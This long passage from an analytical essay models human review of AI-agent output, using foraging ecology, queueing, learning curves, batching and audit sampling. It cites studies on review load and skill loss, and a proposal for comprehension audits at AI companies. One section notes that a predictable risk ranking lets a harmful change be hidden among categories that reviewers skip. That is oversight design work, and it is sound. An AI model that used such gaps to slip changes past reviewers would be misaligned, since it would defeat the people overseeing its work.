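A review bottleneck can come from more items or from items that each take more work. In the capacity condition from *Flow-by-Flow*, V × L ≤ C, extra output raises V, the number of items. Poor drafts raise L, the time each item needs, and also raise V a little because rejected drafts return as new versions. Extra reviewers help in both cases, but if poor drafts are the problem, it may be cheaper to make authors test and read their agents' work before they submit it.

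There are signs that drafts got worse at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study. According to Pipeline Mag, reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, while the size of pull requests stayed flat. Higher volume could explain longer waits, but it is hard to see why a longer queue alone would lead reviewers to request more changes to each pull request. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the work that reaches reviewers as well as increase its quantity.

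Reviewers may instead have become stricter. One of the 21 people interviewed said AI-written changes had caused outages at their company, after which a senior engineer had to approve all AI-generated code. A rule like that, or ordinary suspicion of code that a colleague did not write, would increase requests for changes even if drafts were as good as before.

At the company with the mandate, the evidence points to volume. He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision or receive more requests for changes. Because both groups came from the same month, their reviewers were about equally busy. The comparison's weakness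 is the label, which the company assigns through an internal process and may apply more often to safer changes. By the end, only about one pull request in ten lacked the label, and those may be unusual.

Delay is weak evidence for either side, because small changes in load can cause large changes in waiting time. In the simplest queue described earlier, waits for a reviewer who was busy half the time would more than double if volume rose by 35.7% and nothing else changed. The 60% increase in delay at the typical firm is smaller, as one would expect if people were also moving into review work, and it can be explained without a fall in quality.

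Review labour gives a slightly better idea of how much higher volume and worse drafts each contributed. The typical firm spent only about 6% more labour reviewing each pull request, so if drafts were much worse, reviewers were not giving them much more time. Volume seems sufficient to explain what happened under the mandate, though the typical firm probably had some of both. A study could separate the two effects by giving reviewers an unlabelled mix of AI-written and human-written changes and counting the revisions they request.

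### Reverts, follow-up fixes and the errors nobody found

At this company, the share of merged pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed level or fell slightly. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written had a revert rate 6.7 percentage points lower than comparable ones without the label. If thinner review had let many more errors into the product, some should have come to light and raised the revert rate.

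He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes. In the seven days after an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which is unrelated to defects. Authors of AI-written code were busier in general. Once the study corrected for how many other pull requests they opened, the increase in bug fixes exceeded the increase in features by 0.3 points, a difference chance could easily explain. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study also had no significant change in bug reports per developer, and the estimated change was a slight decrease.

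These results count against a collapse in quality. One would also expect them if many of the lost comments had been about style, or if reviewers had sensibly saved their attention for risky changes and approved the rest with little or no checking, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. The company's automated reviewers may have caught some of the problems that people no longer looked for.

The test for fixes could miss a moderate effect, though. Its significance level implies a margin of about two percentage points either way, so the study could have missed two extra fixes per hundred AI-written pull requests. Authors opened a bug fix within a week after 45.5% of pull requests, mostly for unrelated reasons, which makes a few real repairs hard to detect. The test also counts only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within two weeks.

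A steady error rate also means more errors in total when volume grows. He and colleagues' model implies that, by April 2026, each developer was opening about 1.4 times as many reverts as without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Users of the product are affected by the total number of faults rather than the number per pull request.

Neither measure is suited to finding some kinds of fault. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the agent's billing code ignored refunds but passed the automatic checks. In a real product, such a mistake might surface months later when a customer disputes a bill, and the developer would probably fix it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Security holes can stay open for years before anyone exploits them. Code that works but nobody understands doesn't cause a revert, but it makes the next change slower to write and review.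 The merge rate also held steady, but it is even less informative, because silent approvals keep it high whatever the quality of the code.

Reverts and bug reports are also weak evidence about review because they record only the errors that somebody noticed, and people notice some errors by reading code. A developer who reviews a change often looks at the surrounding code and finds last week's mistake there. If fewer people read the code, the same number of hidden errors would produce fewer reverts, so a falling revert rate could mean better code or less scrutiny. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the two for patents because examiners in Europe and Japan judged the same inventions again, with more time, but nobody reviewed a second time the pull requests that this company approved without comment.

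## More reviewers, practice and batching

If a team's reviewers approve code without reading it, the team can try to get more code checked without handing the work to software. It can add reviewers, let them get faster with practice, or have them check items in groups, and animals do versions of all three.

### Predators also multiply and gather

Holling's numerical response is the rise in the number of predators where prey is plentiful. It happens because well-fed predators survive and breed better, and because other predators move in from elsewhere. Web-building spiders, for example, leave places without prey and settle where there is some. A company can add reviewers by hiring them, which is something like breeding, or by moving developers from coding to review, which is something like migration.

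How much this helps depends on the volume per reviewer. If M items a day arrive for P reviewers, then N = M/P and the checked share is

S = a / (1 + ahM/P)

Doubling both M and P leaves S unchanged, so a team that wants to keep checking the same share of its output has to add reviewers as fast as output grows. The company that He and colleagues studied did not add reviewers that fast, and its volume per reviewer roughly doubled.

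Hiring also takes time. Suppose output doubles every year, a new reviewer needs six months to start and settle in, and the team hires for the output it has today. The team will have enough staff for the output of six months ago, so each reviewer will get 41% more items than planned. A team that meant to keep its reviewers busy 80% of the time would need them to be busy 113% of the time, and its backlog would keep growing. Predator numbers lag behind prey numbers for similar reasons, but an employer can use a forecast to hire early, which is a clearer difference between reviewers and predators than the ability to increase their numbers.

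Moving people is quicker but has a limit of its own. Suppose a developer who directs agents all day produces g items, and a reviewer can check 24. Each finished item takes 1/g of a working day to produce and h = 1/24 of a day to check. If the team checks everything, it finishes

1 / (1/g + h) = g / (1 + hg)

items per person per day. This is the disc equation again, with a = 1 and g in place of N. At g = 96, four people in five have to review and the team finishes 19.2 items per person. At g = 960, nearly 98% of the staff review and the team finishes 23.4. However productive the agents become, a team that only rearranges its own people cannot finish more than 24 items per person per day.

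If items cannot wait, reviewers who share one stream check more than the first formula predicts, because a free reviewer can take an item that arrives while a colleague is busy. Erlang's formula for several telephone lines gives the size of the gain. One reviewer with 24 items a day checks 50% of them, while ten reviewers sharing 240 check 79%. At 96 items a day per reviewer, sharing raises the checked share only from 20% to 24%, because reviewers are rarely free.

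### Getting in each other's way

Larger groups also lose something. Ecologists speak of mutual interference when prey is still available but other predators of the same kind make it harder to get. DeLong and Vasseur write the disc equation with an exponent m for this effect:

f = aMP^m / (1 + ahMP^m)

Here M is the supply available to all P predators. If m = 0, predators do not interfere with one another. If m = −0.7, doubling their number cuts the rate at which a searching predator catches prey by 38%. DeLong and Vasseur collected 51 estimates from 37 studies and based their conclusions on the 35 that came from unbiased methods. The median was −0.7 and the range was −2 to 0. Only one estimate did not differ significantly from zero, so interference seems to be normal among the animals studied.

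The −0.7 does not apply directly to reviewers, because reviewers who divide a stream between them get M/P items each, which is the case m = −1, even if they never disturb one another. If they also got in each other's way, m would fall below −1. Some animals have values that low. For wolves hunting moose on Isle Royale, the estimate within packs is −1.85.

Suppose m is −1.2 for a team of ten, perhaps because people leave items assuming a colleague will take them. At 24 items per reviewer, the checked share falls from 50% to 39%. At 960 items per reviewer, it is 2.4% with or without interference. In this formula, interference lowers only the pick-up share, so the ceiling stays at 1/h.

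DeLong and Vasseur mention a second cost that their formula leaves out, the time predators waste on dealing with each other. For reviewers this is probably the more serious one. They discuss who should take an item, wait for a second opinion, or give an author contradictory advice and then have to sort it out. If each check costs a further time w for every other reviewer on the team, the whole team can check at most

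P / (h + w(P − 1))

items a day. With h = 15 minutes and w = 1 minute, ten reviewers manage 150 checks a day instead of 240, and twenty manage 212 instead of 480. No number of reviewers could exceed 360. The one minute is invented, but any fixed cost per colleague produces a limit of this kind. Two separate teams of ten would manage 300 between them, although they would give up some of the benefit of sharing a stream, and each would know only its own part of the code.

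### How fast practice makes a reviewer

Predators also learn. Birds notice a kind of prey more readily once they have met it often enough, an effect Tinbergen called a searching image. Holling used this kind of learning to explain the S-shaped type III curve.

Practice does not always produce that shape. *Revisiting the influence of learning in predator functional response* reports simulations in which either the attack rate or the handling time improved with each prey animal eaten. The curve became S-shaped only when the attack rate started low and rose quickly. When handling time fell, the curve moved towards the straight line of type I. The paper cites predatory mites that handled eggs faster with experience but whose attack rate did not change. Reviewers who work through a list are probably more like the mites, since they don't have to find the items. They could therefore still be learning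 even if their records showed no S-shape.

Manufacturers have a standard formula for this kind of improvement. A McGraw Hill textbook chapter traces it to the aircraft industry, where the labour needed per aircraft fell by 20% each time output doubled. The National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992) gives it as a power law and credits Wright, who described it in 1936. If Q is the number of checks a reviewer has completed so far and h₁ is the time the first one took, then

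h = h₁Q^(−b)

A 20% cut per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = 0.32. A reviewer who always has another item waiting completes 1/h checks per unit of time:

dQ/dt = Q^b / h₁

Dividing by Q^b and integrating from zero gives Q^(1−b) = (1 − b)t/h₁, and therefore

Q = ((1 − b)t / h₁)^(1/(1−b))

The exponent 1/(1 − b) is 1.47, so cumulative checks grow as time to the power 1.47. The daily rate is the slope of that curve, so it grows as time to the power 0.47. Each doubling of time on the job raises the daily rate by 39%.

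That is a large gain early on and a small one later, because the second doubling takes twice as long as the first. At time t, the reviewer's daily rate is growing at 0.47/t a year, which shrinks towards zero, whereas exponential growth in volume stays at the same percentage. Volume growing at 30% a year starts to grow faster than the daily rate after about 22 months, and volume that doubles every year does so after eight months. The table shows the checked share for one fully busy reviewer, relative to its level after one year.

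| Years of reviewing | Checks per day (year 1 = 1) | Checked share if volume grows 30% a year | Checked share if volume doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 107% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 100% | 42% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 75% | 13% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 28% | 0.6% |

A faster learning rate would delay the decline but not prevent it, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of time. The table is also generous in assuming that the reviewer stays for ten years, that the code they know does not change, and that reading has no minimum time.

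### What people who read scans gain from practice

There seem to be no published learning rates for people who check AI-written code, but radiology has comparable data because trainees are timed as they read one case after another. In *The learning curve in bladder MRI using VI-RADS assessment score*, three readers took an average of 5.21 minutes per case in the first of five subsets and 3.52 minutes in the last. If the subsets were the same size, the power law implies that reading time fell by about 10% with each doubling of cases read, half the rate in the aircraft industry. The trainees in *Learning curves in radiological reporting of whole-body MRI in plasma cell disease* halved their reading times over roughly 26 patients, or about 14% per doubling. They still needed 31 minutes, compared with 4.5 for an experienced radiologist.

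At 10% per doubling, a reviewer would be only about one and a half times as fast after ten years of full-time reviewing as after the first year, instead of three times as fast.

The power law may be too optimistic even at that rate. The bladder study found no significant gain between successive subsets after the third. Its fastest reader began at 3.70 minutes and never improved, while the slowest went from 6.34 to 3.00. This looks more like readers approaching a minimum time than improving endlessly. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, radiology trainees cut 174 seconds per case by their 200th case, 101 of them in the first 50 cases. But the experienced radiologist was about seven times as fast as the trainees, so long practice may bring gains that cannot be seen in a short study.

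### Practice at reviewing and practice at the work

These trainees learned to read scans by reading them, but code reviewers have usually learned to judge code by writing it, and agents now do much of the writing. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that people stay competent to oversee a system through practice that the system takes away.

The best-known experiment on this studied learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. All 52 developers then took a quiz without AI.

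The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67% in its summary. The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without the assistant running into more errors and having to resolve them alone. If they are right, this is a problem for review, because a reviewer has to notice what is wrong with code as well as follow what it does.

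Quiz scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the difference may be due more to the people than to the method.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to a reviewer's. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some worked with an agent that edited their files, so they mostly prompted it and accepted or rejected its changes. The others had a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about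 their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less.

The students then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because it started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the agent group did worse. In both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, so experience still helped students whose agent wrote the code.

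Handling time, h, falls as reviewers get used to the format and the tools, but their skill at verification, which Bartolucci and Vivo call κ, may therefore rise more slowly than it would if they wrote code, or may decline. A reviewer could then check more items each year but miss more of the errors in each, and this would look like progress to anyone who counted only checks. Feedback probably matters too. Radiology trainees can compare their readings with a reference answer, whereas a developer who approves a faulty change may never learn of the fault.

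Neither experiment shows that experienced developers lose skill. Both measured understanding within a couple of hours of the task, and the participants were making something, not looking for errors in somebody else's work. Testing for skill loss would require a study of the same reviewers over months, with planted errors.

The World Economic Forum piece proposes that people who oversee AI should regularly work without it, as pilots fly without the autopilot. Practicing one day in ten would lower a reviewer's maximum from 24 checks a day to 21.6 on average. An overloaded reviewer would still catch more errors overall if practice raised the chance of finding an error by more than a ninth, say from 50% to 56%. That seems a modest gain to expect from regular practice, but nobody has measured the effect.

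### Checking in batches

Part of every check goes on getting ready: opening the right files, recalling what the program is for, working out what the agent was asked to do. If several items need the same preparation, the reviewer can do it once. With a set-up time s, a time i for each item and k items in a batch, each check costs

h = s/k + i

Suppose that s is 10 minutes and i is 2 minutes.

| Items in a batch | Minutes per item | Checks in a six-hour day |
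|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 51 |
| 5 | 4 | 90 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 164 |
| No limit | 2 | 180 |

Batches of ten raise the ceiling fourfold, far more than the MRI readers gained from practice. But a team can make this change only once, and each further increase in batch size adds less. If output doubles every year, it cancels out a fourfold gain in two years and the maximum sixfold gain in about two years and seven months.

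Some animals also handle prey in bulk. A flamingo pumps water through its bill and filters out many brine shrimps with each stroke of its tongue. In theory, filter feeders should have a straight-line, type I response. Deville, Grémillet and colleagues (2013), in *Non-linear feeding functional responses in the Greater Flamingo*, tested this at Basel zoo with up to 13 times the highest density of shrimps found in the wild. They found a type II curve with a plateau of 118 shrimps per second, so bulk handling had cut the time per shrimp to less than a hundredth of a second but had not removed the ceiling. Fitting only the natural range of densities gave a plateau of 29 per second, which is another reason for a team to estimate its ceiling from its busiest days.

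A straight line can come about in another way. Novak, Coblentz and DeLong (2025), in *In defense of the original Type I functional response*, consider predators that go on searching while they handle prey, until they have n at once. Their formula is

f = aN(1 − (ahN)^n) / (1 − (ahN)^(n+1))

With n = 1 this is the disc equation. As n grows, the curve approaches a straight line that levels off at 1/h. Of 2,591 data sets on feeding, 36% supported a linear response of this kind, many more than ecologists would have expected. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, since only about 9% of the data sets that could tell all five candidate curves apart favoured the new formula alone. Barraquand (2025) recommends the paper in *Revising behavioural assumptions leads to a new appreciation*, but had pointed out during its review that being sure of the mechanism would require watching predators handle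 several prey.

Barraquand also traces the idea to a 1980 paper by Sjöberg on zooplankton and queueing theory. The formula is the same as the one for a queue with limited room. A predator that can hold five prey corresponds to a reviewer with one item in hand and room for four more to wait, and both take 83% of the supply when it equals their ceiling. Holding more prey only prevents losses while the predator is busy, and the ceiling stays at 1/h. Batching raises the ceiling by lowering h. A team that lets items pile up and then checks them one by one, with a fresh start for each, lengthens its queue without raising its ceiling.

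### When a batch is sound

The saving depends on how much of the preparation the items share. Ten changes that replace the same outdated function in ten files share nearly all of it, but checking changes to ten different products together saves almost nothing. If half of the ten minutes of preparation is common to the batch, a batch of ten takes 7.5 minutes per item, which allows 48 checks a day instead of the 120 possible when all of it is shared.

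Batching also makes items wait. When 24 items arrive evenly over a six-hour day, the first item in a batch of ten waits two and a quarter hours for the last. At 120 items a day, it waits 27 minutes, so batching adds the least delay when there is the most to review, which is when the team needs it most. Batching works badly at an approval gate, where each agent stops until its item is approved. With ten agents, a reviewer who waited for a batch of ten would start only when all ten were idle.

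The greater danger is that one item looks like the others but needs different preparation. We can roughly estimate this danger with the curve used earlier, in which r minutes of reading find an error with probability 1 − e^(−0.1r), if we count preparation as useful reading. If the agent made the same mistake in all ten items, the reviewer has 30 minutes to notice it and does so 95% of the time. If the mistake is only in the item that needed different preparation, the reviewer has just the two minutes spent on that item and finds it 18% of the time. A reviewer who checked that item alone for 12 minutes, including the right preparation, would find the mistake 70% of the time.

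People may also give later items less than their two minutes. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reviews experiments in which people read a long series of medical images. Time per case fell by 16% over 27 mammograms, 18% over 60 X-rays for fractures, 9% over 100 CT scans and 23% over another 50 mammograms. It fell both for cases that readers called normal and for those they called abnormal. Practice could explain some of this, but it would not explain the drop in detection that the title refers to. These test sets contained far more abnormal cases than is usual in a hospital, and a reviewer who has just approved nine good changes has even less reason than these readers had to expect a problem in the next one.

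A team can reduce the risk by deciding which items to group together before anyone starts reviewing. If ten changes are supposed to make the same edit, a simple comparison of the changed lines will find one that differs, and the reviewer can check it separately. The comparison would not catch an edit that is identical to the others but wrong for the file it is in. Rechecking a few random items from approved batches would show how often that happens.

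## Sampling and ranking by risk

Checking a few random items can tell a team a good deal about a batch, or about everything its agents produce. When the agents produce 960 items a day, the reviewer in the example checks about 2.4% of them. If those items are chosen at random, two days of checks will probably reveal a fault that affects one item in twenty, but almost all of the faulty items will still get through. To stop the worst ones, the reviewer has to choose which items to check, and foraging theory has a rule for making that choice.

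### How many random checks it takes

Let e be the failure rate, the share of items that are faulty, and suppose for now that a check always reveals a fault. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − e, so n of them are all sound with probability (1 − e)^n. A reviewer who wants to find at least one faulty item with probability D needs this to be no more than 1 − D. Taking logarithms gives

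n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − e)

rounded up to a whole number. For a failure rate of 5% and a 90% chance of finding a faulty item, n is 2.303/0.0513, or 45 checks. A 99% chance takes 90 checks, because the second 45 cut the remaining 10% chance of finding nothing to a tenth of that.

Financial auditors use the same numbers. Patron Accounting (2026) reproduces tables from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, for testing whether staff follow a procedure. An auditor who can tolerate departures from the procedure in up to 5% of cases, and expects none, must test 45 cases for 90% confidence and 59 for 95%.

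The formula does not include the volume of output and strictly applies only to an endless supply. In a finite batch the number is slightly lower, because each sound item the reviewer sets aside makes the next one a little more likely to be faulty.

| Items in the batch | Faulty items (5%) | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44 | 4.4% |
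| 100,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 0.045% |

A batch a thousand times larger needs only eight more checks to estimate the failure rate equally well. A reviewer can check only so many outputs in a day, so the share checked falls towards zero as volume grows, but the estimate gets no worse.

Sampling gives a reliable estimate of the failure rate only if the selection is random. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by the Irish audit regulator, requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection. Ordinary code review doesn't do this. Reviewers may prefer short pull requests or ones from polite colleagues, and a hundred clean checks of those are weak evidence about the long ones nobody opened. A team that wants to know its failure rate has to pick some items at random and check every one it picks.

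### Audits of what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to plan the comprehension audits they propose for companies developing the most advanced AI. The audits test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, since their approval means little if they don't.

The auditors, preferably from outside the company, pick a contribution such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of commits. They study it without telling its contributors, then call them to a meeting at short notice so they have little time to cram. For perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display information but not to answer questions. At least one person present must know the answer for each important aspect, but nobody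 has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to hold back every system that depends on the contribution until its people have filled the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits would be needed to find at least one failure:

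| Failure rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

An audit is an extremely long check. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or some 45 hours per contribution. No company could audit all its work at that rate, but 22 audits would be about as informative for a company with 20,000 contributions as for one with 500.

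The table assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Suppose that 10% of contributions would fail because two teams out of twenty understand none of their work. Twenty-two audits spread at random over all contributions have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If the auditors saved effort by picking two teams at random and auditing eleven contributions from each, the chance would be only 19%.

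No company has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at exposing ignorance.

### What a clean sample leaves open

The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If n random checks find nothing wrong, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is roughly −3. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of random samples of that size would contain a faulty item.

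In a five-day week at 960 items a day, the reviewer completes 117 checks. If all of them are clean, the failure rate is below about 2.6%, which could still mean up to about 25 faulty items a day.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one item in 10,000 is faulty takes about 30,000 clean checks, or five years of this reviewer's work. If one item in 10,000 were faulty, an output of 960 items a day would include a faulty one about every ten working days. The reviewer would find the first after 427 working days on average, by which time about 41 faulty items would have been produced.

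These numbers are still too favourable, because reviewers miss faults. Auditors distinguish sampling risk, the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, from non-sampling risk, of which IAASA lists failure to recognise an error as an example. If the reviewer finds a fault only 73% of the time, as with the 13-minute readings assumed earlier, e in the formula must be replaced by e × 0.73. The reviewer then needs 62 checks instead of 45 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one fault when 5% of items are faulty. A week in which the reviewer finds no faults is still consistent with a failure rate of 3.5%, or 34 faulty items a day.

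Sampling is therefore good for estimating how often agents make mistakes, but not for catching every mistake. It can still prevent a lot of harm. IAASA notes that when the errors in a sample share a feature, such as a location or type of transaction, the auditor may decide to examine every item with that feature. Similarly, a developer who found that an agent had ignored refunds in one sampled change could search all the billing code the agent wrote for the same mistake, so one check might lead to dozens of repairs.

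Knowing the failure rate doesn't help when a single action does irreversible damage. If one in 10,000 of an agent's actions deletes a database that has no backup, someone has to pick out that action from the other 9,999 before it runs. Bodkin and colleagues also expect auditors to rely on signs of risk when failures are rare. If auditors use those signs to identify a kind of item that fails once in a hundred times, they would probably find a failure in about 300 random checks of that kind.

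### Which kinds of item are worth a check

Suppose output comes in two kinds, A and B, and a reviewer can see at once which is which. The disc equation extends to this case. In the version derived by Cressman, Křivan and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior*, translated into the terms used here, the number of checks of kind A is

f_A = a_A N_A / (1 + a_A h_A N_A + a_B h_B N_B)

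The formula for B has a_B N_B as its numerator and the same denominator. Time spent on either kind reduces the number of checks of both. The denominator gains one term for each additional kind.

If a check of kind A is worth v_A and a check of kind B is worth v_B, the reviewer gains v_A f_A + v_B f_B a day. Value here could mean the average harm a check prevents, in place of the energy a predator gains. That harm is the chance that the item is faulty, times the chance of finding the fault, times the harm the fault would do. The reviewer chooses the pick-up shares a_A and a_B to maximize the total gain.

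The kind with more value per minute of handling, say A, is always worth taking. Kind B is worth taking only if

v_B / h_B > v_A N_A / (1 + h_A N_A)

The left side is what a minute spent on B yields. The right side is what a minute yields on average if the reviewer checks only A, including time spent waiting for the next A item. If the left side is smaller, a reviewer who checks a B item loses more from missed A items than the B item is worth. Foragers should therefore take all of the B they meet or none of it, which ecologists call the zero-one rule.

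For example, suppose a review day has 360 minutes, and ten items of kind A, perhaps changes to billing code, arrive in that time. Each takes 30 minutes to check and is worth 10. Items of kind B, which might be changes to help pages, take five minutes each and are worth 0.5. Waiting for the ten A items and checking them would take 360 + 300 = 660 minutes and yield a total value of 100, or about 0.15 a minute. The reviewer should skip B because it yields only 0.10 per minute of checking.

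If only four items of kind A arrive a day, A alone yields 40/(360 + 120), or 0.083 a minute, and B becomes worth taking. B is worth taking when fewer than about 5.1 items of kind A arrive a day. The next table shows the results when 200 items of kind B arrive.

| Items of kind A a day | Reviewer's choice | A checked | B checked | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Skip B | 5.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
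| 10 | Take B | 2.2 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 4 | Skip B | 3.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | Take B | 1.0 | 48.6 | 34.1 |

When there are ten items of kind A, a reviewer who also checks kind B completes eight times as many checks as one who checks only kind A, but prevents a fifth less harm. A manager who looked only at the number or share of items checked would reward the reviewer who prevents less harm.

The rule does not depend on the number of items of kind B. If 20,000 changes to help pages arrived instead of 200, the reviewer should still skip all of them and, if skipping takes no time, would check as much billing code as before.

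That last condition is demanding. Cressman and colleagues also consider a predator that must spend time identifying its catch, and conclude that it should do so only if this is quick enough. Otherwise it does better to eat whatever it meets. In the example with ten items of kind A and 200 of kind B, sorting is worthwhile if it takes less than about 49 seconds an item. With 2,000 of kind B, it has to take less than nine seconds. Trivial items can therefore still overwhelm the reviewer, because recognising them takes time. A reliable label on each item lets the reviewer skip this step, and becomes more useful as output grows.

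The rule also changes if items can wait. A reviewer working from a list can check all ten items of kind A in 300 minutes and use the remaining hour to check twelve of kind B, without missing anything important. The reviewer spends any leftover time on kind B, and skips it completely only when there are twelve or more items of kind A a day.

Animals follow the rule loosely. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reviewed two decades of tests. One of the theory's critics counted that foragers preferred the more profitable prey in over 75% of the relevant studies. Tests consistently rejected the zero-one rule, since animals usually take some of the poorer prey. Results were mixed on whether the abundance of the poorer prey matters. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, found that a praying mantis behaved as predicted but warned that other explanations also fit.

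The broader pattern, that diets narrow when food is abundant and widen when it is scarce, seems secure. *This Week's Citation Classic*, a retrospective on a 1966 paper by MacArthur and Pianka, describes this finding as exceedingly robust. If reviewers behave similarly, they will neglect minor changes when there are many important ones to read, and this need not mean they are careless.

### People who forage for information

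There is some evidence that people choose this way when they look for information. In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) took models from foraging ecology and replaced energy with the value of what a person learns. They started from a form of Holling's disc equation in which the rate of gain is the value gained divided by the total time spent searching and handling. They argued that when information is abundant, the real problem is how to make the best use of people's time.

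A person who searches a database has been compared to a wolf hunting prey, and one who sets up a filter to a spider waiting at its web. A reviewer whose work arrives in a list is more like the spider.

Pirolli and Card's main example was Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large collection of documents into about ten groups and displayed typical words and titles from each. A user picked promising groups, and the program sorted their contents again. Pirolli and Card treated the groups as kinds of prey whose profitability depended on how many of the documents were relevant. Under the inclusion rule, a user should open a group only if it is likely to yield at least as much per minute as the better groups already do. They gave junk mail as an everyday example. If reading it isn't worth the time, one should ignore it no matter how much arrives.

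To find out how long each step took, Pirolli and Card timed four people, themselves included, as they searched a collection of over a million documents. This gave them times to put into the model but barely tested it. A later experiment came closer to testing it. Pirolli and Card (1999) developed the theory further in *Information foraging*, and lecture slides by Kang and Cui, *Information foraging, interface design, and human factors*, summarise the result. The model predicted that people would choose one group of documents for hard topics, one for medium topics and two for easy ones. On average they chose 1.38, 1.63 and 2.25, so they were somewhat less selective than predicted, as animals also tend to be.

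Pirolli and Card used the optimum to describe what a well-adapted searcher could achieve, without claiming that people calculate it. They expected people to have limited knowledge and to settle for choices that are good enough.

The basic foraging model assumes, as Stephens points out, that the forager already knows the value of each kind of item. This assumption fits reviewers less well than readers. A reader can usually tell within a minute of opening an article whether it is useful, and so can learn which kinds to open. Reviewers often get no such feedback and have to estimate the value of each kind, often from a risk score that somebody else designed.

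### When the score is wrong or easy to anticipate

Ranking by risk depends on the quality of the risk score, which varies widely. *SPLASH* (2026) compared ways of choosing among six AI-written programs for the same task. The best AI score led to a secure program 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for conventional analysis tools and 54.0% for a random pick. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor that read each piece of code eight times flagged 30% of the defective code and 16% of the correct code.

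Suppose a team used flags of that quality to choose what to check, and that 48 of its 960 items a day were faulty. The flags would mark about 160 items, 14 of them faulty. A reviewer who checked only flagged items would reach about 21 a day and see 1.9 faulty ones, compared with 1.2 in a random selection. The reviewer would never open the 800 unflagged items, which would include the other 34 faulty ones.

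The zero-one rule makes this error hard to notice. A team that never checks kind B gets no evidence that it has undervalued B, and its records may look excellent. Checking the risky items thoroughly doesn't provide that evidence. ISCA, Singapore's accountancy institute, gives the example of an auditor who tests every sale above S$10,000. These sales are not a sample of all sales, so the auditor cannot project the results onto the smaller ones and has to test those as well.

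People can also work around a ranking they can predict. Someone who wanted to hide a harmful change could put it in a help page, which reviewers never check. Developers who mean no harm but are in a hurry will also soon learn that changes with a certain label go through quickly, and will start labeling their work that way. Skipping one kind of change therefore raises its failure rate.

The usual reply is to use part of the review capacity for random checks. Bodkin and colleagues propose choosing some audits at random, either across the whole organisation or within each part of it, alongside those that auditors choose for risk. Auditors may drop a risk-based audit after looking into the work, but they must carry out the random ones. Bodkin and colleagues would also report the two sets of results separately, because the failure rate among contributions picked for risk would overstate the rate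 for the whole company.

In the example with the flags, suppose the reviewer spends a tenth of the day on random checks of unflagged items, which allows about 12 a week. About 4.2% of those items are faulty. If the reviewer recognises every fault, the first one turns up after two weeks on average, and there is a 90% chance of finding one within five weeks. The team then knows that its flags miss many faults. Because the random checks leave less time for flagged items, the reviewer finds about one fewer faulty item every two weeks. With a more accurate score, that loss would be larger and the random checks would find fewer faults.

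The right size for the random part depends on how much the team trusts the score and how quickly it needs to know if the score stops working. Random checks deter people who would mislabel many changes, because reviewers will eventually check some of them. They offer little protection against someone who needs to get only one harmful change through. If reviewers randomly check 12 of 4,000 unflagged items a week, they have about a 1 in 330 chance of checking that change.

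## Automated review and what still reaches people

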